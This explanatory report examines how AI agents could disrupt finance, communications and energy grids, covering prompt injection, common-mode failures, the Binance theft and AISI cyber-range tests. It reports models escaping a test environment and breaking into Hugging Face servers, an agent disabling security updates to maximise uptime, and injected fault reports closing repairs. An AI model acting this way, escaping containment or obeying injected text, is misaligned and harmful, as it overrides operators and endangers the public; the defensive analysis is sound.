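# How networked AI systems could disrupt finance, communications and energy grids

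## Infrastructure, AI agents and the steps from a fault to a large outage

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or security, such as electricity grids, payment systems and telephone networks. These systems run on software and depend on one another, and their operators increasingly use AI in them. Many connected AI systems could therefore disrupt them if an attacker directs the AI, if the AI oversteps its instructions, or if many AI systems fail at the same time.

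The usual US definition of critical infrastructure, from a 2001 statute, covers systems and assets so vital that their loss would be debilitating for security, the economy, or public health and safety. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, a page from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists sixteen such sectors, including energy, communications and financial services. The definition has been hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a national database of vital assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks as well as dams and nuclear plants. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations individually. A stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, but its intended users, including CISA, told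 government auditors that it was of little use. Part of the problem is that an asset's importance depends on what else relies on it, which a list of sites doesn't show.

These organisations use two kinds of computer systems. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, payroll and customer accounts. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as the heating and door locks in an office block or the switches in a power company's substations.

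The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) explains why office IT and OT need different care. Staff can restart a faulty office PC, but engineers often cannot restart a control system without interrupting production, so they plan outages days or weeks ahead and test each software update before installing it. Control equipment lasts ten to fifteen years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and some of it runs operating systems that are no longer supported, so a known flaw can stay unfixed for a long time. Isolation used to offset some of this risk, because OT ran on specialised hardware with its own protocols and had little contact with outside systems. Operators have lost much of that isolation by moving to standard computers and networks to allow remote access and links to business systems.

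An attack surface is all the points at which someone can enter a system, mislead it or make it fail. For a bank or a grid operator, it includes every machine that can be reached from the internet, every supplier with a login and every employee with an email account. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, wants organisations to justify keeping each plugin, vendor connection and long-lived password, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026).

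### Agents and agent populations

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or another program. A chatbot asked about trains to Leeds lists them, while an agent with access to an email account and a payment card can also choose a train, buy the ticket and email the person the traveller is visiting.

Each tool that an agent uses is also a possible way in for an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that monitors email. An attacker emails it instructions to download malware, and it does. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, text in a model's input makes it follow an outsider's instructions. The agencies also describe a purchasing agent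 with wide access to a company's finances, mail and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The logs look normal because the approvals come from a trusted agent.

The purchasing agent is hypothetical, but because of risks like this the agencies advise organisations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive work. They also note that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations seem to be using them for more sensitive work already.

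An agent population is a large number of AI agents that share models, tools, messages or an environment, whether or not anyone meant them to work together. Suppose ten thousand people each ask a personal assistant to buy tickets at nine o'clock for the same concert. Nobody designed the assistants to act as a group, but if they run on the same model, many may try the same site at the same second and retry at the same interval when it stalls.

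Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers can duplicate AI software easily, spreading the vast cost of training one model over millions of copies. Large populations of near-identical agents are therefore likely. Errors that would be tolerable in a single agent can compound in a network, and copies of one model can go wrong in the same way at the same time. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) cites research in which one compromised agent spread harmful behaviour to others, and in which false information persisted and grew as agents exchanged it. It is less clear whether a working bank or grid would behave like those test networks.

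### Three routes to harm

Attackers can direct AI agents through agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets AI models carry out several stages of a computer intrusion with little human direction. On 30 November 2026 CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA gave no count. Attackers who broke into a power company's office systems would still need to take many more steps to cause a blackout.

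In CISA's view, the frameworks add speed and scale but do not change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. The added scale is still a concern. Roth argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and spent their time on valuable targets, so an obscure organisation with odd old software mostly faced crude automated scans. Cheap agents make it practical to study such an organisation closely. For now the tools are noisy, which helps defenders notice them, but an alert that arrives in seconds does little good if managers then need an hour to decide whether to take a production system offline.

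Agents can also exceed their instructions without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause reboots, which leaves the system vulnerable. In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited the episode when he warned of a swarm of agents that could take over the internet.

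Others think "rogue" is the wrong word. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Hürriyet Daily News that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, inside a test environment with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security firm SentinelOne, called it negligence. They may well be right about the blame, but an outside company faces much the same practical problem either way, because the break-in happened without a human attacker behind it.

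Legitimate AI systems can also fail together without an attack or an agent exceeding its limits. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many components fail at once for one shared reason. In the best-known recent example, which did not depend on AI, a cybersecurity firm's faulty software update in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted financial companies, hospitals and government offices around the world. AI adds new shared dependencies. Operators that rely on the same AI provider all lose the service when it goes down. Executive Gov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports official advice to spread work across providers and, for infrastructure operators, to keep manual fallbacks ready.

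Real events may combine these routes. The same advice covers attackers who use up an organisation's AI quota so that its legitimate users lose access, which is a directed attack that looks like an ordinary outage. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because they need different defences, and better intruder detection, for example, would not stop a bad update from a trusted supplier.

### Six links from a fault to a large outage

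None of these routes leads straight to a national emergency. A large disruption needs a chain of events:

1. Access. An intruder, a straying agent or a faulty instruction gets into an organisation's systems.
2. Reach into a system that matters. It gets from there to something that the service depends on, such as grid controls or a payment engine.
3. A local failure. A substation disconnects, or a bank's payments stop.
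4. Spread within the sector. Neighbouring power lines take on the lost line's load and overload in turn, or other banks wait for money that does not arrive. A sequence like this, in which each failure shifts load or removes support and so causes the next, is a cascade.
5. Spread to other sectors. Mobile masts run down their batteries, and card terminals lose their connection.
6. Slow recovery. Operators cannot restore service before the damage mounts up.

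A break at any link limits the damage. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two CISA test intrusions that showed this, both at critical infrastructure organisations that had asked for the test. At one, CISA's team took over several workstations, gained higher privileges and moved on to further systems, and the security staff never noticed. At the other, the staff caught and isolated the first attempt. The testers had to start again from an assumed breach, as though they were already inside, and the staff intercepted part of that work too. Although two volunteers are a tiny sample and the tests concern only the early links, the same testers got very different results at the two organisations.

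An intruder who gets into a system may also fail to find the parts that matter most. The Congressional Research Service traces the idea of critical infrastructure to the years between the two world wars, when American and British military theorists speculated that bombing an enemy's industry and civilian morale might bring victory with fairly few resources. During the Second World War, Allied planners had persistent trouble identifying the few factories and systems whose loss would cripple the enemy's war economy. Even successful raids often had less effect than planned because the wider economy adapted. An intruder in an unfamiliar grid faces a similar problem, though access to the operator's own documents makes it easier to identify targets.

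American policy now addresses both ends of the chain from an initial fault to a large outage. One approach hardens individual assets, which mostly affects access and reach. The other uses spare capacity, contingency plans and attention to how sectors depend on each other to keep the service going when some assets fail, so that any single asset matters less. NIST likewise recommends that components be able to fail without causing problems elsewhere, and that plants be able to step down from full automation to manual operation. Since May 2026, CISA has also urged operators to plan for isolation during a crisis (Collins, 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). They would disconnect their OT from suppliers, telephone networks and their own business systems, keep essential services running, and repair whatever an attacker had damaged.

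Accidents can start partway through the chain. A storm that brings down a power line starts with the local failure and needs neither access nor reach. The faulty update of 2024 came from a supplier whose software was already on its customers' machines, so the first two links were in place before anything went wrong. It also hit many sectors at once, so the failure did not need to cascade from one to the next. Any estimate based on an intruder overcoming six obstacles in order will leave out such events.

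If each of the first five links in the chain, from access to spread across sectors, succeeds half the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance of success (0.5⁵). These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. In this example, an attacker who is fairly good at every step still usually fails, and a defender who cuts the chance of just one link from a half to a tenth lowers the total to about 0.6%.

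If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, 22 independent attempts give a roughly even chance of at least one success, and 100 give a chance of about 95%. This is why CISA's remark about speed and scale deserves attention even if the techniques are old. But attempts are rarely independent, and a barrier that stops the first may also stop the other 99.

A shared cause can also make the whole sequence more likely. Suppose the same flawed software runs at every stage, so that anyone who gets past the first link has a 90% chance of getting past each of the next four. If the chance of getting past the first link is still 50%, the chance of the whole sequence is about 33%. If an accident starts with the first two links already in place, only three remain, and at 50% each the chance of completing the sequence is 12.5%.

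### Reach, duration and harm

An outage can be large in reach, duration or harm. Reach is how many people, places or machines lose service. Duration is how long they go without it. Harm is the resulting deaths and injuries, financial losses, damaged equipment or lost confidence. Headlines often give only the reach, perhaps because people can measure it on the first day.

The number of people or homes an outage reaches can be a very misleading measure of its severity. If a million homes lose power for ten minutes, they lose about 167,000 home-hours of electricity. If ten thousand homes lose power for three days, they lose 720,000 home-hours, more than four times as much. The harm also depends on facts that neither measure includes, such as whether it is freezing outside, whether the hospital's generator starts, and whether anyone relies on a breathing machine at home. The usual account of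 the 2024 update mostly lists who was affected, including airlines, news outlets and hospitals, without comparing the harm from a late flight with the harm from a disrupted hospital ward.

After 2009, the US government began to rank its critical assets more strictly, using thresholds for deaths, economic loss, the length of mass evacuations and effects on national security. It did not use the number of customers without service. NIST notes that when power or transport fails, the economic losses can extend far beyond the systems that are physically damaged. It also counts the loss of public confidence as an effect, and for a bank that loss can last longer than the outage.

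## AI components inside banks, networks and grids

How much harm an AI component can do inside a bank, a telephone company or a power grid depends largely on what happens to its output. Some components only produce a forecast or a warning, and a person decides whether to act on it. Others act within fixed limits, such as a fraud filter that can hold a card payment for an hour but cannot close the account. A few act without anyone approving each step and with no hard cap on what they can change. The same model could do any of these jobs, depending on the permissions engineers give it.

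### Where AI is in use

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, lists uses of AI in physical plant. It arranges them by the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing an industrial site into levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, the controllers beside them at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine learning, which learns from past data to forecast or classify, is typically used at levels 0 to 3. Large language models (LLMs), which work with text, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may process data exported from the plant. The list mixes established uses with potential ones and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common each use is.

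Grid operators forecast demand and then dispatch power stations, that is, choose which ones run and how hard. The forecast is advisory as long as a person sets the schedule. Most of the supervisory uses that CISA and its partners list are also advisory. Models check for early signs of equipment trouble, predict when a machine will need maintenance, or recommend an action to the operator. Closer to the machinery, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that help balance load or keep equipment in a safe state, and these probably act within fixed limits. Manufacturers have also begun to build models into their devices, for example to predict changes in a grid's frequency.

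Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, writes in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* that AI systems already manage energy distribution, and that in finance agents handle fraud detection, loan approvals and real-time trading decisions. She names no operator or bank and cites no survey, so it is hard to tell whether she means software that acts alone or software that advises control-room staff.

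In network management, AI often has an advisory role, looking for unusual traffic and alerting a security team. The CISA list also includes autonomous defence of office and plant networks, where software can act before anyone has read the alert. Depending on its settings, it could disconnect just one suspicious laptop or the server that every branch uses to log in, which would itself cause an outage. Mobile operators also use software that moves traffic between neighbouring masts within preset ranges, and some of it needs no machine learning.

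In August 2026 Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, launched a product that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a customer's account, with the customer choosing how much freedom the agent gets. According to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), the product has no built-in loss limits, and customers have to control the risk through limits on a subaccount. An agent can lose all the money it has access to, so a customer who confines it to a subaccount holding $200 risks $200 rather than their whole balance. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents and hazards, so its details need some caution.

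Fraud filters can hold or refuse a payment but rarely have other powers. Most figures on their success come from the companies that run them. The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026) reports Binance's claim to have protected $1.98 billion from 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in the first quarter of 2026, or about $86 an attempt. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because it depends on an estimate of what customers would otherwise have done.

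Customer service has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Ewbank's example is from healthcare, where Amazon offers more than 200 million Prime members an agent that interprets lab results, manages appointments and supports prescriptions without involving a clinician in every routine exchange. A bank's chatbot might likewise advise a customer about a fee, refund it up to a fixed limit of £50, or change the phone number on the account. A single mistake in that last, seemingly routine task could give a thief control of the account, because the bank may send its security codes to the new number.

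### How false data, hostile text, suppliers and settings cause failures

False input data can make a sound model give a wrong answer. A temperature sensor may stick, a data feed may repeat yesterday's values, or an intruder may alter the readings. The model processes the false data as usual, and its software shows no fault. A model can also give wrong answers because conditions have changed since it was trained, which engineers call drift. For example, a demand model trained before a town installed rooftop solar panels will overestimate how much power the town draws at noon. A wrong answer does physical harm only if someone trusts it or if the model has permission to change a setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to hold. CISA and its partners advise operators to train staff to check the AI against other sensors and what they can see and hear themselves.

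False alarms are a less obvious version of the problem, and the agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs on one day in 1,000, and a model catches 99% of faults but raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days. Over 1,000 days, it will give about one real alarm and ten false ones. Staff may learn to ignore the model if it only advises them, and if it can shut down the plant, it will cause about ten needless shutdowns for each justified one.

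Prompt injection only works on components that read language. An LLM receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow. If a telephone company uses an agent to read customers' fault reports, someone could submit a report that contains an order to close every open fault in the district. An agent that only summarises reports might produce a strange summary, which a dispatcher would probably notice. An agent with permission to close faults might close them all, and repair crews would not be sent out.

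As Ewbank points out, the attacker in such a case doesn't have to break into the network. Developers train models to resist injected orders and add filters to catch them. Neither method stops every attack, so it also matters what the agent can do when both fail. A purely numerical forecasting model takes no text as input, so it can't be attacked this way. LLMs can, but they are mostly used on the business levels, which gives some protection. That protection weakens if the company later gives its office agent a login to the control room.

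Attackers can get into a company through a supplier or tool that staff already trust, by compromising an installer, an update or an outside service. The AI may go on giving good answers while a program installed alongside it steals passwords, or the attacker may alter the answers themselves. The attacker uses access the company granted in advance, often for good reasons such as remote maintenance. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners tell buyers to ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and to find out where the product's models run, whether it can work offline and how to switch the AI off.

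Misconfiguration can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose an engineer who means to limit a controller to 50 megawatts enters the number in a field that expects gigawatts. The controller works as configured, but its limit is a thousand times too high. Permissions can also be set wrongly. A technician might give a service account (a login used by a program) full administrator rights for an afternoon's test and forget to remove them. Months later, a minor bug in that program can affect the whole system.

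CybersecAsia quotes Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, as saying that a single misconfiguration can cascade across a company's systems when accounts of this kind are poorly governed. His firm sells software for managing credentials, so he has a commercial interest in this view. But the government agencies also worry about machine accounts, and want operators to log an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines.

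### One wrong forecast with three levels of permission

In a hypothetical region, demand peaks at 10,000 megawatts (MW) every evening this week. The grid operator schedules power stations to supply the forecast peak plus a 10% reserve, so yesterday's schedule was 11,000 MW. Overnight, a weather feed freezes on an old reading from a mild day, and the AI forecasts a peak of only 8,000 MW. Based on that forecast, the operator would schedule 8,800 MW including the reserve, 1,200 MW less than people will use at the peak.

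If the AI is only an adviser, its forecast appears on a scheduler's screen. She sees that it is 2,000 MW below yesterday's peak despite the frost outside, so she calls the weather desk. Correcting the error takes ten minutes. But if the forecast has been right every day for three years, she may accept it without checking, and the outcome is then the same as if the AI had no restrictions.

Now suppose the AI controls the schedule but needs approval to change the total by more than 5% a day. It tries to cut 2,200 MW but can cut only 550, leaving 10,450 MW. The evening passes without a blackout, but spare capacity has fallen from 1,000 MW to 450, and the loss of one large power station could use that up. If nobody investigates why the controller hit its limit, it can cut another 5% the next day, which lowers the schedule to about 9,930 MW and leaves the region short of power. In this example,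 limiting the size of each change delays the shortage by a day, so the operator also needs to set a fixed minimum below which the AI cannot go.

An unrestricted controller schedules 8,800 MW at once. By evening the region is short by 12% of its demand, and some of the power stations left out of the schedule need hours to start. The operator must import electricity, find reserves elsewhere or deliberately disconnect some users to save the rest of the grid (load shedding). A real operator would update its forecasts during the day and could catch the mistake as demand rose past the prediction, but this would help only if someone could overrule the controller in time.

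### The official guidance on AI in plant and on agents

CISA and its partners advise operators to ask, before adding AI to operational technology, whether they need it or whether an established tool would do. Their example is a fictional company that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The company requires that false alarms be rare and that data collection not push network use above 80% of capacity. It identifies a risk of replacing equipment too early, which is fairly mild because the AI only advises the maintenance team.

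Much of the technical advice concerns which way data flows. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant. This makes it harder for an intruder who takes over the model to reach the machinery through it, although the intruder could still mislead the people who read its output. The design suits a forecasting tool well but is less useful for an AI that runs equipment, because that AI has to send commands into the plant.

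For AI that does act on equipment, CISA and its partners want a person involved in critical decisions, thresholds at which the system hands over to conventional automation, and a way to return to manual operation. They also write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They recognise that human involvement is an imperfect safeguard, because a fault in an AI that directly influences control can escalate before operators notice it, and staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run the plant without it. This loss of skill may well get worse as the AI improves, since operators get very little practice if the system fails only once in five years.

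The guidance is voluntary. Existing international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and the agencies don't know whether current tools for explaining a model's decisions are adequate for OT. Several security vendors and the oil company BP contributed to the document, though its advice to try simpler tools first does little to help vendors sell AI.

The agentic AI guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners focuses more on delegated authority. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes agentic systems as made up of agents that rely on LLMs. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) dates the 30-page document to 1 May 2026 and calls it the first cybersecurity guidance on agentic AI from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the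 five countries whose agencies wrote it.

A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* identifies three of the main risks. Agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them, enlarge the attack surface and reduce accountability. The inherited weaknesses matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because injected text that would make a chatbot reply rudely can make an agent transfer money. If one agent drafts a payment, another checks it and a third sends it, an auditor may be unable to find a person who approved it.

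The agencies recommend starting an agent on low-risk work and extending its role step by step. This is sensible, but success at the early tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent may process 10,000 honest invoices correctly without ever receiving a malicious one, and that record would provide almost no evidence of how it would handle one.

### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. According to the company's 3 November account, reported in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), an engineer who helped run the exchange's wallets tried to install an AI coding tool in June and downloaded a tampered copy of another program. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and changed the affected credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what his job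 was and who his colleagues were.

In September they approached another engineer through a real job-hunting site. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, they put him through two rounds of interviews for an invented job and gave him an "assignment", which he downloaded to his work computer. It contained malware that his security software did not detect. On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two more engineers. On one of those machines they found a token, a stored digital pass that let its holder deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used the token to reach the service that authorises transfers.

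The service then approved the thieves' transactions. In The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi said that once attackers control software with permission to sign, it hardly matters whether the secret key is safe. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted the next day, reported no evidence that a key had leaked.

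In the first stage of the theft, five wallets sent out about 233 million units of the currency XRP between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC. The attackers had also given themselves a standing authority over some of Binance's wallets, according to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026). Binance paused withdrawals, but the authority stayed in force because it was recorded on the blockchain, outside the withdrawal system. Binance splits control of its keys among several parties so that no single stolen key can empty a wallet, which also meant that no single key could cancel the authority at once. The company revoked it at 00:10, about four hours after the first transfers. It says it froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion and will cover customers' losses.

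The theft is not in doubt, and the FBI also puts it at more than $6 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *'Political provocation': North Korea hits back at FBI's $6B Binance hack allegations*. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, denied the accusation and called it a political provocation. ABC News' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack, criticizes FBI probe* (2026) also reported the denial.

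AI's role is much less clear. On 30 October analysts told The National that they saw no sign of AI in the attack, and in its first statement Binance blamed an engineer's laptop. Binance's later report that the attackers had misused the company's own AI tool does not necessarily contradict these accounts, because the analysts were discussing whether the attackers had used AI of their own. But Binance has not explained which function of the tool they exploited, as Mynavi News notes, and its brief description fits two possibilities. The tool could have been able to run commands on colleagues' computers, which would make it a serious failure of permissions, or it may only have helped the attackers find useful information, as an internal search engine could.

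Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the only new element. The fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permission are all familiar, and none of them required AI. That seems right on the published facts, so the case is weak evidence that AI makes such thefts possible, but better evidence that internal AI tools need the same access controls as any other powerful program. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, though a company would probably rebuild anything the attackers had touched. Binance also plans an independent review, which could establish what the tool did.

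### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown by 2028

In February 2026 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2028 misconfigured AI in cyber-physical systems, meaning computers joined to machinery, would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. The accompanying commentary suggested that the cause might be a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal point. CybersecAsia, which quotes the prediction without naming Gartner, objects that it came in a press release rather than a study with a full method. Critics of the prediction add that such claims spread easily through the marketing of companies that sell protection. The objection is fair, though the experts CybersecAsia names are executives of security companies.

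The G20 has 19 member countries, excluding its two regional unions, so the forecast period from February 2026 to the end of 2028 covers about 55 country-years. For even odds of at least one such shutdown in that time, each country would need about a 1.25% chance per year, equivalent to one shutdown somewhere in the group every four years or so. The word "will" in the forecast suggests confidence closer to 95%, which would require about a 5.3% chance per country per year, or roughly one national shutdown every year across the group. These calculations assume that each country is equally likely to have a shutdown, independently of the others, which might not hold if many of them used the same faulty product.

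Little history supports a rate that high. CybersecAsia points out that infrastructure failures have rarely begun with AI errors alone, citing the Colonial Pipeline in the United States, which stopped in 2021 after criminals attacked the company's office IT. The operators halted the pipeline as a precaution while they checked how far the attack might spread. Past rates are an imperfect guide when companies are adding AI quickly, but wide use would not be enough for the forecast to come true. That would also take AI with permission to change something vital, a setting bad enough to cause a shutdown, and operators who fail to step in.

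There is also no official estimate to use instead. According to Ewbank, congressional auditors found in December 2024 that the US government's guidance for assessing AI risks to infrastructure did not fully address how likely attacks were or how much harm they could do. The Department of Homeland Security agreed to fix this.

The forecast's wording would also make it hard to score. If an AI tool wrongly reported an intrusion and cautious managers closed a pipeline for two days, some people would count that as a shutdown by misconfigured AI and others would blame the managers. People could also disagree about whether a two-hour regional power cut was "national". The mechanism is believable, as the invented grid with the frozen weather feed suggests, but the press release did not supply the evidence needed to support Gartner's date or its confidence. Counting how many grid and pipeline operators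 let AI change control settings without approval would be a good start.

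## AI agents as intruders in infrastructure networks

An operator that never lets AI control its machinery may still face an AI agent used by an intruder. To cause an outage, the agent would have to get into the operator's network, find something the service depends on and make it fail. Agents now perform the early steps well in tests, and criminals and spies use them for those steps. There is much less evidence about the later steps.

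Most intrusions follow roughly the same stages, whoever carries them out. The intruder studies the target from outside, then gets in, often with a stolen password or through a known flaw that nobody has fixed. The first machine is rarely valuable, so the intruder looks for passwords and connections that lead to others, and tries to gain an administrator's powers. The intruder then carries out the purpose of the break-in, such as copying files or locking them for ransom. At a water company, someone might start with a receptionist's laptop, take over an administrator's account and end up with the records of 200,000 customers but no way to stop a pump.

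### From the office network to the machinery

Segmentation usually separates the customer records from the pump controls. It means dividing a network so that an intruder or fault in one part cannot easily reach another. In a well-segmented network, an engineer in the office can reach the pump controls only through one guarded machine with a separate password. Many companies fall short of this because every link for remote maintenance or live meter readings is another route between the parts.

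Some control equipment can be reached directly from the internet, so an intruder does not have to go through the office network. ExecutiveGov reported that in December 2025 CISA and allied agencies warned of opportunistic attacks on critical infrastructure by pro-Russian hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) who had got into operational technology (OT). The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, summarising a Financial Times article, also lists attacks in 2026 on the control systems of American water companies and on freezers in European supermarkets, but does not connect any of them with AI agents. The attacks show that office IT and OT are not separated in some places.

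Control equipment is also unfamiliar to most intruders. Windows laptops work the same way in different businesses, so a technique that succeeds in one office will probably work in many others. But two neighbouring water companies may run controllers from different makers, bought 15 years apart and set up by contractors who have since retired, so what an intruder learns at one may be of little use at the other.

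An intruder can have full access to a controller without knowing what it does. Suppose a water company's screen shows a valve labelled V-104. Closing it might cut off a town, or it might only send water to a second tank until someone notices. The plant's engineers know which, because they know the physical process. Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear programme in 2009, took years to prepare, and according to Antena 3 its makers built a physical copy of the Iranian centrifuge systems to test it first.

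Many plants also have separate safety systems, which shut the process down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. In 2017 hackers with links to Russia attacked the safety systems at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attack could have caused a major accident, but the malware unexpectedly made the plant shut down, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, another summary of the Financial Times article. Safety systems protect people and equipment better than they protect the service, because customers still lose electricity when a power station shuts down to protect itself.

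These obstacles matter most to an attacker who wants a particular kind of damage. An attacker who would settle for any stoppage needs less knowledge, and human groups caused such stoppages in Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016. Robert Lee, the chief executive of the industrial security firm Dragos, thinks AI will make this even easier. In the Financial Times article, he argues that hackers can use language models to read equipment manuals and study past accidents, and that owners often protect OT badly because it used to be so hard to attack. His firm sells protection for such systems, but the argument is plausible. However, the manual for a valve controller doesn't explain what V-104 does at a particular waterworks, so an attacker using a model would also need the site's stolen drawings.

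### Colonial Pipeline and Volt Typhoon

An intruder can interrupt a service without ever reaching the machinery that provides it. In May 2021, a criminal group called DarkSide locked computers in Colonial Pipeline's office network and demanded a ransom, and the company shut down its pipeline as a precaution. The pipeline system, about 5,500 miles long, carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from Texas to the New York area and supplies roughly 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company paid about $4.4 million and restarted the line after five days, but by then worried drivers had emptied thousands of petrol stations.

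The criminals did not need to know anything about pumps or valves, because their attack led cautious managers to stop the fuel supply themselves. That was probably the right decision given what the managers knew that morning. An AI agent skilled in office networks may therefore be able to stop a service, at least where the operator can't quickly tell whether its plant is safe. But criminals extort thousands of organisations every year, and very few of those attacks have cut off fuel to a large part of a country.

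Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the United States links to the Chinese state. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI said that the group had broken into the IT networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The intruders mostly used stolen accounts and the administrative tools already on the machines, so they looked much like ordinary staff. The agencies found little there worth spying on and concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment, in a future crisis or war. China denies this.

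Human intruders ran that operation, and AI agents so far seem poorly suited to such work because they are fast but easy to notice. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects the current tools to fall for decoys that defenders set, according to Help Net Security. An agent that tries 500 passwords in a minute will not stay hidden for five years. But AI could help with the quieter parts of such a campaign. If a group had already copied thousands of engineering documents, a language model could, without setting off alarms in the victim's network, search them for the few pages that describe a substation.

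### The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

The best controlled evidence on what agents can do inside a network comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps to take over the network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

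In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the range, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder.

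AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to infrastructure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. No model could finish it in April, but the newer Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts in May.

In earlier attempts at Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part, and so did GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Neither model got far enough to show whether the control equipment would have stopped it. Once Mythos Preview could get through the IT part, it sometimes completed the whole attack, so the industrial steps evidently did not always stop it. But Cooling Tower has only seven steps, and attacking a real plant may require far more knowledge of the industrial process.

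Three successes in ten attempts show that a model can do it, but ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The ranges are easier than real networks in several ways. AISI gives the agent initial access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. Its experts build each range around a chain of weaknesses that leads to the goal, whereas a real network might have no such chain. The ranges have no defenders to remove the intruder, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it is building ranges with active monitoring and response.

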